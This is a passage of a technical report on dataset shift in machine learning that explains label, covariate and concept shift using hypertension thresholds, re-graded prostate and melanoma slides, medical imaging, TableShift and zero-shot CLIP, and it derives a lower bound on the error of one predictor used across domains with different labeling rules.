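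Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, built a similar check for chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They estimate the target's prevalence, resample the reference images to match it, and compare the two sets again. If the images no longer differ, the cause is prevalence. If they still differ, the method reports covariate shift, alone or together with a change in prevalence. (The paper's formal definition of prevalence shift holds p(y|x) fixed, but resampling by class only makes sense if p(x|y) is fixed, as in the definition used here.)

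Roschewitz and colleagues looked for differences both in the classifier's outputs and in general image features from a network trained without labels. The outputs were better for detecting changes in prevalence but poor for detecting changes in the mix of scanners. With 250 mammogram exams, the output test detected 25% of the scanner changes, while tests based on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The researchers report that the combined method classifies the shifts accurately, and they warn that applying a label shift correction to a covariate shift can badly damage calibration. Their three categories don't include concept shift. If the non-influenza infections started to cause fever, a method of this design would probably classify the change as covariate shift.

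When p(x|y) does change, labeled data from several places can help. Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, show that a developer cannot in general recover the target's p(x|y) from unlabeled target data. Recovery becomes possible if, for each class, the target's p(x|y) is a mixture of those in the labeled source domains, and if the classes' distributions differ enough to tell them apart. With labeled records from hospitals that had already seen the other infection, and with more symptoms than fever, the clinic might work out which epidemic it has. A collection of unlabeled inputs, however varied, doesn't offer this benefit.

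*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines how much of a real shift class proportions explain, using classifiers that predict early on whether a language-model agent will complete its task. The classifiers' calibration got worse when they were applied to agents built on other language models. Correcting the classifiers with the true proportions of successes and failures, which no developer would have in practice, reduced the overall calibration gap from 0.106 to 0.042 for predicted failures, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for predicted successes. For some agents, a gap of more than 0.10 remained.

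### Models with no training proportions

The reweighting formula divides by p_source(y), which a developer can calculate by counting labels in the training set. A zero-shot model such as CLIP, which classifies images without fine-tuning by comparing each image with the class names, has no labeled training set for the task. The relevant proportions are those of the concepts in its pretraining data, which outsiders usually cannot see.

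Those proportions still affect its answers. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that CLIP predicts some breeds too often on a set of pet photographs in which all breeds are equally common. The paper's method uses the user's estimate of the target proportions, so it doesn't need the unknown source proportions. It assigns images to classes so that the totals match the estimate and the model's scores for the assigned classes are as high as possible overall. Suppose one image scores 0.4 for class A and 0.6 for class B, and another scores 0.1 and 0.9. Classified separately, both go to class B. If the user knows that the classes are equally common, the method assigns the first image to class A and the second to class B.

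When the proportions were accurate, this raised average accuracy by 4.8% on image tasks and about 16% on text tasks. Shin and colleagues prove that the method gives the best possible predictions if the model is calibrated for its source, the user's proportions are right, and p(x|y) hasn't changed. *Improving Zero-Shot Models with Label Distribution Priors* (2022) also relies on a user's estimate.

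Others try to estimate the pretraining proportions. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) searches for the class proportions that give the lowest error when removed from the model's scores. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) estimates them from unlabeled images of the new task, on the view that a few concepts dominate most pretraining collections. Han and colleagues instead assume that CLIP's pretraining proportions are equal for all classes, then run EM as the target images arrive. They report better accuracy than earlier methods across 14 datasets, but equal proportions are hard to reconcile with the skew that Shin and colleagues found.

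CLIP scores some classes too low because of how they are named, for instance an aircraft model listed without its manufacturer. If it predicts few aircraft of that type, either the name is a poor match or the type is rare in the target data. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) points out that the text alone is not enough to tell these causes apart, so its method builds a set of class proportions for each and uses the target images to choose between them.

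Typed decision models take a list of options and return a probability for each. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) imagine a bank that routes messages with such a model and sends a message to a person when the model's confidence is below 90%. After an outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. The researchers tested replacing the missing source proportions, p_source(y), with the model's average prediction on unlabeled development data before running EM.

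On simulated shifts, this correction lowered the calibration error of Jev, a commercial model, by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 on hate speech. It made no significant difference on three other datasets. Recalibrating on labeled examples helped much more. On the two datasets where the correction helped, the average prediction was also far from the true class proportions, so EM may have been partly correcting the model's own bias toward certain labels. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the changes in class proportions mattered less than the calibration error these models had from the start.

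### TableShift

Most of these experiments create label shift by resampling, which keeps p(x|y) fixed. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) instead uses real differences between domains. It compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with tabular data, such as whether a patient has hypertension or whether a borrower will repay a loan.

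Accuracy fell most where the class proportions changed most. The table gives the four tasks with the largest changes, with the loss for a well-tuned standard model:

| Task | Source and target differ in | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Will a student answer the next question correctly? | school | −34.5 |
| Will a borrower repay a home equity loan? | outside estimate of credit risk | −22.6 |
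| Does a person on a low income have public health insurance? | disability status | −14.5 |
| Does a college have a low completion rate? | type of institution | −11.2 |

On the other 11 tasks, the loss was between 1.3 and 6.3 points. Across tasks and methods, the loss correlated with the change in class proportions (r = 0.71). A regression on source accuracy and that change explained 99.6% of the variance in target accuracy. This fit looks almost too good, and it is based on only 15 different shifts, regardless of how many models Gardner and colleagues trained on each.

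This doesn't prove that label shift in the strict sense causes most of the losses. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in p(y), whichever kind of shift caused it, and they say in a footnote that this stretches the term. In the loan task, the two domains differ in estimated borrower risk, so their repayment rates were bound to differ, and borrowers who repay probably don't look the same in both.

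The methods meant to withstand label shift did not close the gaps, and they often lowered accuracy on both source and target. These results don't test the reweighting formula, because the benchmark allows no target data, labeled or unlabeled, from which to estimate the new class proportions. The methods instead had to train models in advance to handle any mix of classes, for example by minimizing the loss on the class where it was highest. Even the best correction could not have recovered all the lost accuracy, since a target with a more even mix of classes can be harder for any model, as January was for the influenza classifier.

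## Concept shift: when the same input gets a different label

A developer who knows the target's class proportions can correct for label shift with a formula. Concept shift has no general correction, because p(y|x) can change in any way, and the information a developer needs depends on why it changed. People may label by a different convention, a factor missing from the input may differ, or the world may have changed so that the same evidence now supports a different label.

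### The same slides, ten years later

Pathologists grade prostate biopsies under a microscope using the Gleason score, which is higher the more abnormal the glands look. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of the evidence on mild prostate cancers, includes four studies in which pathologists regraded old slides. In the largest, by Albertsen and others, a pathologist re-read biopsies from 1990 to 1992 about a decade later, without seeing the original scores. Of the 454 biopsies first scored 6, the pathologist raised the scores of 171 (38%) and lowered the scores of 22 (5%).

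The slides were the same, so neither p(x) nor any patient's cancer had changed. This is a very pure case of annotation shift. The second reader was a prostate specialist and the first readers may not have been, which could account for some of the difference. But in a smaller study by Smith and others, two pathologists re-read biopsies they had graded themselves about ten years before, raising the grade of 8 out of 23 and lowering the grade of 2.

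The review attributes the trend partly to official changes, including a 2005 conference decision that widened the definition of one of the higher-grade patterns, and partly to unofficial changes in pathologists' habits. Annotation shift can therefore happen without an announced rule change. Albertsen's pathologist had finished by 2004, so the 2005 decision can't explain those 171 upgrades.

### A factor missing from the input

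Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, describe a system that learned to move work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on its workload, including how often its programs used the disk and how much memory they needed. The system's only inputs were queue lengths, and the same length could mean overload under one workload but not under another.

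The workload is a hidden variable, written u. The probability of a label given the input is an average over its possible values:

p(y|x) = Σ_u p(u|x) p(y|x, u)

Suppose a queue of ten jobs means overload if the jobs are long but not if they are short. In a cluster where 80% of such queues consist of long jobs, p(overloaded | ten jobs) is 0.8. In a cluster where 20% do, it is 0.2. If u is job length, the rule p(y|x, u) is the same in both clusters, and only p(u|x) differs. A developer who records job length can use one model for both clusters. Recording more about the tissue would not have settled the score for the prostate slides, because the way pathologists scored the tissue had changed.

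### When the evidence changes its meaning

In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a commercial model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had caused a run of false alarms. The definition of sepsis had not changed, but fever became much weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis once a new virus was giving patients fevers too.

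One could call the virus a hidden variable that was absent from every earlier record. The practical difference is what a larger dataset could contain. Workloads vary from one cluster to the next, so a developer could collect labeled examples of each kind. Records from every hospital in the world through 2018 would include no patients with the new disease. Labeled records gathered under several conventions include the relevant cases, but their labels contradict each other.

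### Five shifts in medical imaging

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) classify shifts by which step in producing the data has changed. They add a variable z for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. A scanner turns z into the image x. The label y is either something that affected the anatomy, such as a disease, or something a person wrote down after looking at the image.

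| Shift | What changes | Example | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | p(z), the mix of anatomies | one hospital has older patients | covariate shift |
| Annotation | p(y\|x), how people label an image | trainees label the images instead of senior radiologists | concept shift |
| Prevalence | p(y), how common the disease is | a study recruits as many sick people as healthy ones | label shift |
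| Manifestation | p(z\|y), how the disease shows in the body | a disease damages a different part of the organ | concept shift |
| Acquisition | p(x\|z), how the scanner renders the anatomy | a scanner with lower resolution | covariate or concept shift |

The last column differs from the paper in two rows. Castro and colleagues use "concept shift" only for annotation shift and classify manifestation shift as "conditional shift", a change in p(x|y). But a change in how a disease looks, such as the influenza strain that causes fever less often, normally changes p(y|x) in a way that a change in class proportions doesn't explain, so this report counts it as concept shift.

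They match acquisition shift to "domain shift". Acquisition shift often just makes images look unfamiliar, but it can also change what a familiar input means. Suppose the cuffs at one clinic read 8 mmHg too high. A patient who reads 134/76 there has a true pressure of 126/68, which is below the American threshold for hypertension. At a clinic with accurate cuffs, the same reading is above the threshold. The model has seen this input many times, but its correct label is different at the first clinic.

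The remedies differ too. Under population shift, a model remains valid in the new place as long as its training data covered the kinds of patients found there. Developers can use the reweighting formula for prevalence shift, and they can reduce acquisition shift by standardizing images, for example their resolution and brightness. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for annotation shift without assumptions about how the labels changed, and they suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data, which they call "tedious and time-consuming". They say manifestation shift is also impossible to correct without strong assumptions.

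Real datasets usually combine several of these five types of shift, so a drop in accuracy between two hospitals rarely has just one cause. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* applied the classification to a mammogram model and found all five types relevant. In the test data, 36 of 78 cases from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from a commercial collection. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and those in the commercial collection were older. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that such shifts occur together more often than not. For example, a study's eligibility criteria can change the inputs, the class proportions and p(y|x) all at once.

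### Labels that people read off the image

Castro and colleagues divide prediction tasks by the direction of cause and effect. In a causal task, the input causes the label. For example, a radiologist planning radiotherapy outlines the tumor on a scan, and the outline depends on what the scan shows. In an anticausal task, the label causes the input, as when a biopsy-proven cancer changes how a patch of skin looks. The terms come from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012).

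To tell causal tasks from anticausal ones, Castro and colleagues ask whether digitally editing the image before it was labeled could have changed the label. Erasing a tumor from a scan would change the radiologist's outline, but erasing a mole from a photograph would not change the laboratory's report on the tissue. The same photograph can be used for both kinds of task. Predicting a dermatologist's rating of a skin image as "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" is causal, while predicting the biopsy result for the same lesion is anticausal.

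Schölkopf and colleagues argue that whether x causes y or y causes x determines which conditional distribution is likely to stay the same. They assume that the process by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If x is the cause, a change in p(x) is therefore no reason to expect a change in p(y|x). Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the machinery may well be the same, so a model of splicing in one species could work on another. If y is the cause, p(x|y) is likely to stay the same, and p(y|x) changes whenever the class proportions do.

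The premise also affects what can be learned from unlabeled data. When x is the cause, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so more unlabeled scans don't help predict where radiologists place the edge of a tumor, and more blood pressure readings don't show whether doctors diagnose hypertension at 130 or at 140. When y is the cause, the inputs are a mixture of what each class produces, p(x) = Σ_y p(y) p(x|y), so their distribution can reveal something about the classes. In Schölkopf and colleagues' handwriting example, a person who intends to write a 7 produces a 7-like image, so unlabeled images of the same digit tend to resemble each other. The clinic could estimate the prevalence of influenza from fevers alone for the same reason.

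The evidence for the prediction that unlabeled data help only in anticausal tasks is suggestive. Schölkopf and colleagues re-examined results from three published studies of learning with unlabeled data, but they proved no theorems and ran no new experiments. According to the later review *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), the results fit the prediction. Castro and colleagues knew of no systematic test in medical imaging, and they allow that unlabeled images can still make an imperfect model more stable on a causal task.

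Under this principle, a change in p(x) is no reason to expect p(y|x) to change, but p(y|x) can still change on its own. A cell's splicing machinery has been stable for a very long time, but a committee or radiology department can change how it assigns labels at any time, and the images would not show the change. When the mechanism has changed, Schölkopf and colleagues' solution starts from labeled pairs from the target domain.

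Some labels are hard to place in this division. A radiologist may rely more on a blood test than on the image, so a label taken from the radiology report may not be a reading of the image. Castro and colleagues also ask whether an expert's readings can be treated as biopsy results if they almost always match them. They leave this open and recommend that researchers state which assumption they make.

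Biopsy labels also depend on a pathologist's reading. According to *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, when researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital had old skin samples re-evaluated after 20 years, about a third of the lesions first diagnosed as atypical moles were rediagnosed as melanoma. *Not Your Mother's Melanoma* describes a re-reading by Frangos and others in which some pathologists reversed their own earlier verdict of "benign" on the same slide. Predicting the laboratory's report from a photograph of the skin is anticausal by the editing test, because editing the photograph would not change the report, but the convention pathologists used for the diagnosis changed anyway. Castro and colleagues list annotation shift only for causal tasks, which is too narrow if "biopsy-proven" labels can change like this.

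### Four lookalikes

Several other problems produce wrong or inconsistent labels and are easily mistaken for concept shift. The table compares them by whether the correct label for an input differs between domains and whether more data of the same kind would help.

| Problem | Does the correct label differ? | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | no | yes, because the errors average out |
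| Annotators in one domain disagree | no | only to measure how often they disagree |
| A spurious correlation stops holding | no | no, but cases that break the correlation would |
| The training data fit several rules | no | no, but cases on which the rules differ would |
| Concept shift | yes | no, but labels from the target or a statement of its rule would |

Random errors go in both directions. If clerks at every clinic enter one diagnosis in ten wrongly, about 90 of 100 patients with a reading of 172/96 will still have the right label, and a model trained on enough records will learn the right answer. In the re-graded prostate slides, however, the pathologist raised almost eight scores for every one lowered. Random errors could explain part of that imbalance, because Albertsen's comparison starts from slides with a first score of 6. If most cancers in the collection deserved more than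 a 6, random errors alone would produce more corrections upward. A study by Swanson and others avoids this problem by including all 499 surgical specimens regardless of their first score. The second reading was higher for 66% and lower for 3%, although *Low‐risk prostate lesions* rates that study at high risk of bias.

**Disagreement within a domain** can be large. The same review describes a study by De la Taille and others in which four pathologists graded 537 prostate images. One put 44.2% of them in the lowest category and another put 74.4%. For many images, p(y|x) is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, and a perfectly trained model can at best predict that, for example, 60% of pathologists would choose the lower grade. Collecting more opinions on each image would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the disagreement.

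Disagreement among annotators becomes concept shift when the mix of annotators changes. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* cites research in which specialists in skin pathology gave the same lesions more severe diagnoses than general pathologists did. If a model were trained at a hospital where generalists read the slides and then used at one where specialists do, p(y|x) would change, because the label depends partly on the pathologist's training, which is not in the input.

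**Spurious correlations** cause more confusion in the literature than the other three. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia partly from marks left on the X-ray by the imaging device. The model fails at a hospital with different devices, where the marks no longer correlate with pneumonia. If the lungs visible on an X-ray are enough to determine its correct label, that label is the same at both hospitals, but the probability of pneumonia given the marks alone differs.

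Whether this counts as concept shift depends on whether one defines the shift over the whole input or over the features a model extracts from it. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) uses the term for both, depending on context. The distinction affects the remedy. If the shift is only in the extracted features, variety can help, because X-rays from many hospitals would weaken the false association, whereas more from the first hospital would strengthen it. But if the lungs on the film are ambiguous, the marks may carry real information. Suppose one hospital uses its portable machine only for patients too ill to stand, and another uses it for everyone. An unclear film with the portable machine's mark then has a different probability of pneumonia at each hospital, which is concept shift over the whole input.

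**Training data that fit several rules** leave a model with no basis for choosing among them. The student health records, which had no systolic reading above 150, are an example. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a related effect, in which training on limited data favors a simple function that fits well where inputs are common and badly elsewhere. In both cases one labeling function is correct everywhere, and for the student records, labeled readings above 150 from any American clinic would identify it. The American and European thresholds, however, are each correct in their own place, so more labels from one place don't help a model learn the other's rule. The error this forces on a model that sees only the reading can be calculated exactly.

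### What counts as the input

Whether a shift is a concept shift depends on what the input contains. A blood pressure reading of 134/76 has one label in the United States and another in Europe. If the developer adds the location to the input, that one input becomes two, (134/76, United States) and (134/76, Europe), and each has a single label under current guidelines. The labeling function is then the same in both domains and only the frequency of the two inputs differs, so the shift is now a covariate shift.

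Adding a column for country solves the problem only if the model can learn the European rule. A model trained on labeled records from both places can learn both thresholds. A model trained only on American records has never seen an input marked "Europe", and nothing in those records shows how that mark should affect the label. The column turns concept shift into a case of unfamiliar input, so pretraining could in principle fill the gap, but only if the pretraining data connect Europe with 140/90 and the model uses that connection.

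Reddy and colleagues show in a simulation that the extra column helps. The outcome depended on an observed variable x and a hidden one, and the average of the hidden variable differed between environments. Within every environment the outcome rose with x, but a linear model trained on x alone predicted that it fell as x rose. Adding summary statistics of x for each environment, such as its mean and spread, corrected the direction. Another observed variable that carried information about the hidden one improved the predictions further, and a model given the hidden variable itself did best.

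The choice of added column also matters. In their preprint, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) consider a study across several hospitals whose patients differ in age, and recommend giving the model each patient's age along with the image. The hospital's name would also capture the difference in age, but only for hospitals in the training data. Age can still help at a new hospital if the model was trained on patients of similar ages.

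No added input column helps if the rule changes without any pattern. Widmer and Kubat mention an extreme case from learning theory, in which the correct answer switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. Adding the date to the input would not help, because every date would be new and its label could not be predicted from earlier ones. Tracking a changing rule requires assuming some limit on how far or how often it changes.

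### Labels that are wrong by their own standard

Annotators who follow a different labeling convention can produce the same labels as annotators who misapply the shared one. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* summarizes a Swedish study in which Egevad and others asked 73 pathologists and 12 trainees to grade 20 prostate images that an expert panel had already graded. Of the 1,700 grades, 70.5% matched the panel's, 22.5% were too low and 7.0% were too high. All the participants were supposed to be using the same grading system, and after a teaching session on it, 86.6% of their grades matched.

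If a developer trained a model on the first set of grades and the panel judged its answers, p(y|x) would differ between source and target, so by the formula this is concept shift. But the source labels were wrong by the source's own standard, and the developer could correct them without learning a new convention. Collecting thousands more grades from the same people before the teaching session would not have removed the errors, because they were mostly toward low grades and would not have averaged out as random errors would.

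A single database entry can be ambiguous in the same way. "Average 134/76, no hypertension" is an error in a Boston clinic's records but correct in those of a Madrid clinic that follows the European guidelines. To decide whether to fix the entry or train on it as is, a developer has to find out which rule the clinic's doctors meant to apply.

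## Why more varied inputs cannot choose between two labeling functions

A classifier that receives only an average reading of 134/76 gives the same answer in Boston as in Madrid. Boston's doctors diagnose hypertension at that average and Madrid's doctors, if they follow the European guideline, do not, so the classifier is wrong in one of the two cities. More blood pressure readings would not help. The argument for this has three premises:

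- The two domains label some of the same inputs differently.
- The predictor sees only the input.
- The added data contain no labels made by the target's rule.

If two domains label some of the same inputs differently, a predictor that receives only the input can't be right on those inputs in both domains. If the added data also lack labels from the target domain, they don't show which labeling rule the target uses, assuming the inputs themselves hold no clue to the rule.

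### The error no predictor can avoid

Call the source's rule f_S, the target's rule f_T and the predictor h. Assume for now that both domains have the same p(x). Let δ be the share of inputs that the two rules label differently, and let err_S(h) and err_T(h) be the shares of inputs that h gets wrong in each domain. Then for any h,

err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ δ

If f_S and f_T label an input differently, the predictor h is wrong about it in at least one domain, because h returns the same label in both. Such inputs make up a share δ of each domain, so they contribute at least δ to the sum of h's error rates in the two domains. Errors on other inputs can only raise the sum.

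This follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance from f_S to f_T is at most the distance from f_S to h plus the distance from h to f_T. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a version that also covers uncertain labels. If 90% of Boston's patients with a given reading have hypertension and only 20% of Madrid's do, a model that assigns one probability to that reading will have errors on the two figures that add up to at least 70 percentage points.

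The proof doesn't depend on the size of the model or the amount of training data, so the bound is the same for a small classifier and for one pretrained on every blood pressure reading ever taken.

For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 15% of readings fall between the American and European thresholds, and that each city has 1,000 patients. These are the errors that four classifiers would make, if they made no mistakes on the other readings:

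| How the classifier handles readings between the thresholds | Errors in Boston | Errors in Madrid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hypertension (American rule) | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Never hypertension (European rule) | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Hypertension from 135/85, with 90 of the 150 patients below that | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| A coin toss for each patient | about 75 | about 75 | about 150 |

The average error over the two cities is 150 out of 2,000, or 7.5%, and no classifier can do better. With three or more possible labels, the total error can be higher because a classifier can mislabel the same input in both cities.

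The bound applies to the sum of the two errors, so one of them can still be zero. A classifier used only in Madrid can apply the European rule and make no errors. The bound is a problem for a developer who wants one classifier for both cities, or who doesn't know which rule the target follows. A classifier that reproduces Boston's labels perfectly is wrong about exactly 15% of Madrid's patients.

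### When the domains have different inputs

Two cities seldom have the same distribution of readings. Without that assumption, the bound becomes

err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ Σ min(p_S(x), p_T(x))

where the sum runs over the inputs that the rules label differently. For each of these inputs the predictor is wrong either in the source, which costs p_S(x), or in the target, which costs p_T(x). The cheaper of the two errors is the least it can pay.

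Suppose the readings between the thresholds are distributed like this, evenly within each band, and leave the diastolic value aside:

| Systolic average | Share of Boston's readings | Share of Madrid's readings | Cheaper error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 to 134 | 10% | 2% | 2%, in Madrid |
| 135 to 139 | 5% | 8% | 5%, in Boston |

The two errors sum to at least 7%. The classifier that achieves this diagnoses hypertension at 132 but not at 137, which doctors would not accept. The best single threshold is 130, where the errors sum to 10%. So the bound can be lower than the total error a sensible classifier could achieve.

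If every input on which the two labeling functions disagree occurs in only one of the domains, the sum is zero and the bound is trivial. One predictor can then be right in both domains, because it can label each of these inputs according to the domain where it occurs.

### Pooling the labels

The obvious response to two conventions is to collect labeled records from both. Without a column for country, though, the model learns the proportions of the pool, as in the earlier example of mixed records. If 70% of the records with an average of 134/76 come from American clinics and 30% from European ones, its best output for that reading is a 70% probability of hypertension. More records only bring it closer to this figure:

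| Records with this reading | Typical distance of the estimate from 70% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points |

At all of these sizes, a classifier that picks the more probable label diagnoses hypertension. If the split is 70/30 for all the disputed readings, the classifier is wrong about 15% of Madrid's patients, the same as if the pool had no European records. Its error over the pool is 30% of 15%, or 4.5%, and no predictor that sees only the reading can do better on that mixture. If the developer adds European records until they make up 55% of the pool, the classifier switches to "no hypertension" for the same readings and makes its errors in Boston instead. In both cities, the diagnosis for these readings depends on which clinics sent more records.

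The 70% output is also hard to interpret. A model can give a similar figure for a single reading of 131/78 because one reading doesn't establish a patient's average. Measuring the patient again would reduce that uncertainty but wouldn't resolve a disagreement between guidelines.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Learning for Open-Ended Data*, describe the same problem for images from the web. Some people label a picture of a red sphere "red" and others label it "sphere", so a single model trained on both gives each label a probability of one half. They measure this conflict by a dataset's mapping rank, the smallest number of functions needed for every labeled example to agree with at least one of them. Ordinary training data have a mapping rank of 1. If the rank is higher, no single function, however flexible, can fit every training example. The pooled hypertension records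 have a rank of 2, which would stay at 2 if fifty more countries contributed, because there are only two possible labels.

Zhang and colleagues address this by training several models side by side. Each batch of labeled data must come from a single domain, and only the model that already fits the batch best learns from it. With hypertension records, one model would probably learn the American rule and another the European one. Choosing between them for a new clinic would require labeled records from that clinic.

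Other developers reconcile the labels before they merge datasets. *An Empirical Study on Multi-Domain Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2022) covers models that assign a category to every pixel of an image, and its six datasets define those categories inconsistently. When one dataset's category lies inside another's, its procedure splits the larger category into the smaller one and the remainder. When two categories only partly overlap, it splits them into three. For *MSeg* (2021), researchers similarly compared images by hand wherever category names were alike, and reduced 316 categories to 194.

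The same approach would give hypertension records three classes: below both thresholds, between them, and above both. The class determines the diagnosis in either country. But someone has to know both rules and be able to sort the old records. If a record contains only the word "hypertension" without a blood pressure reading, nobody can tell whether it belongs in the middle class or the top one.

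*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector for personal identifiers such as passport and card numbers. Public datasets for this task can use conflicting definitions, for instance on whether a credit card number counts if only the last four digits are visible. Hsu and Berlin discarded the old labels, wrote one detailed definition for each of 12 categories, and had a language model relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 datasets using those definitions. This removes the conflict from the training data. The detector's labels will still be wrong for a customer who wants a different definition, and more text relabeled in the same way would not change that.

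### What inputs reveal about the rule

The bound shows that one predictor can't predict well in both domains. It leaves open whether a developer who has seen very many target inputs could work out which labeling function applies there. Schölkopf and colleagues rule this out when the input causes the label, by assuming that p(x) contains no information about p(y|x). Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, prove what follows from such an assumption for a Bayesian learner.

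Let θ describe the distribution of readings at a clinic and let ψ be the clinic's rule, which is either "from 130/80" or "from 140/90". Before seeing any data, the learner has a belief p(θ) about the readings and a separate belief p(ψ) about the rule, and neither depends on the other. The learner then receives labeled records D and unlabeled readings U. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ, ψ | D, U) ∝ [ p(θ) · p(readings in D and U | θ) ] · [ p(ψ) · p(labels in D | readings in D, ψ) ]

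The unlabeled readings appear only in the first bracket, which doesn't contain ψ, so the learner's belief about the rule depends only on the labeled records. If the learner starts at 50% for each rule, it will still be at 50% after a million unlabeled readings from Madrid.

Labeled records quickly change the probability that each rule is the right one. If clerks enter one diagnosis in ten wrongly, a single Madrid record with 134/76 and "no hypertension" raises the probability of the European rule from 50% to 90%, and three such records raise it to 99.9%. A record of 172/96 with "hypertension" does not change the probability, since both rules give that label. If the two rules disagree on 15% of patients, 20 labeled records chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one such patient.

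Geiger and Kern also consider a learner whose initial beliefs link the inputs and the rule. In their simulation, the effect equals the cause plus a random amount with average ψ, and the learner initially believes that ψ has a correlation of 0.75 with the average cause, θ. After unlimited inputs with an average of 1 and no labels, the learner's estimate of ψ moves from 0 to 0.75. Geiger and Kern prove that any such movement comes from the initial belief, because for a given θ, additional inputs don't change what the learner believes about ψ.

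In the same way, a developer who believes that clinics with high readings are mostly American will lean toward the American rule after seeing high readings. The readings indicate the kind of clinic, but the developer needs another reason to link that kind of clinic to a threshold. Pretraining can provide this link if the data include labels or text that tie certain inputs to certain rules, but unlabeled readings can't.

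The independence of cause and mechanism is an assumption, and it suits some labeling rules better than others. If a teacher gives an A to the top tenth of the class, the distribution of scores determines the cutoff, and someone who knew this rule could work out the cutoff from unlabeled scores. The hypertension committees, by contrast, based their thresholds on risk and trial results, so a clinic's readings alone don't show which threshold it uses.

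*Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2015) proves an exact result for one narrow problem, filling in the gaps in an increasing function. It expresses independence as a geometric condition on the function and the distribution of its inputs. Unlabeled inputs help if and only if that condition fails.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) collected published results on learning from unlabeled text. Unlabeled data improved scores by an average of 0.04 points on 55 tasks where the input caused the label, and by 1.70 points on 50 tasks where the label caused the input, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). The averages fit the theory, but gains in the first group had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so unlabeled data helped noticeably in some studies and lowered scores in others.

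The paper also ran a controlled test with English text and an encrypted copy of it. Adding random errors to one of the two versions made that version the "effect". Unlabeled data raised the translation score by 1.8 to 4.1 points when the model predicted the effect from the cause, and by 38 points in the opposite direction. A small gain in the causal direction is compatible with the theory, since unlabeled text can also make a poorly trained model more stable.

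These experiments measure how well a model learns one fixed rule, so they don't test whether inputs could reveal a change of rule. The paper adds that researchers usually apply the independence assumption to physical processes, and that the assumption may fail for social ones, where people can adapt what they write to whoever will respond. Annotation is also a social process. If an organization loosens its definition of hate speech whenever complaints increase, the stream of comments carries some information about the definition.

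### How large is the disagreement?

The bound is small when the rules rarely disagree. If two hospitals label 1% of their images differently, the average error of a shared classifier is at least 0.5%, which is probably less than its error from other causes. In that case, the developer would do better to spend the budget on more varied inputs.

Two sets of labels can also disagree much more than their category names suggest. Hsu and Berlin compared their new labels with the original ones on a public benchmark of identifiers in eight languages. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the examples that either set marked as positive were positive only in the original set. One such example was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the original labels counted as containing a passport number. The new definition requires the surrounding text to indicate a passport. Words that name the category,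 such as "passport", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that both sets marked as positive, but in only 0.24% of those that only the original set marked.

On a second benchmark, the two sets of labels mostly agreed. They differed most on IP addresses, where 29% of the positives appeared only in the new labels. Nearly all of these were addresses inside a web link.

Some of these disagreements are not clean differences of convention. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of the disagreements from the first benchmark, and their judgments matched the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. Some of the remaining examples were inconclusive, and others contained a number that could be identified by its format alone, such as a Swiss social security number.

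These percentages are shares of the positive examples, whereas δ is a share of all inputs. Suppose 2% of texts contain a passport number under at least one definition, and the definitions disagree about 80% of those. Then δ is only 1.6%, and the bound on the average error is 0.8%. When positive cases are rare, δ can be small even if the definitions disagree about most of the class that the user cares about. Hsu and Berlin therefore measured recall, the share of true identifiers that a detector finds. Their detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones, so the winner changed with the definition in at least two comparisons.

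### Inputs that show where they came from

A predictor that sees only the input can often still infer the domain, because inputs often contain traces of where they came from. A bare reading of 134/76 has no such traces, but a doctor's note with the same reading is in English or Spanish, mentions local drug brands and uses a local date format. If the notes from Boston and Madrid always differ, no input occurs in both domains, and one classifier can apply the American rule to the Boston notes and the European rule to the Madrid notes.

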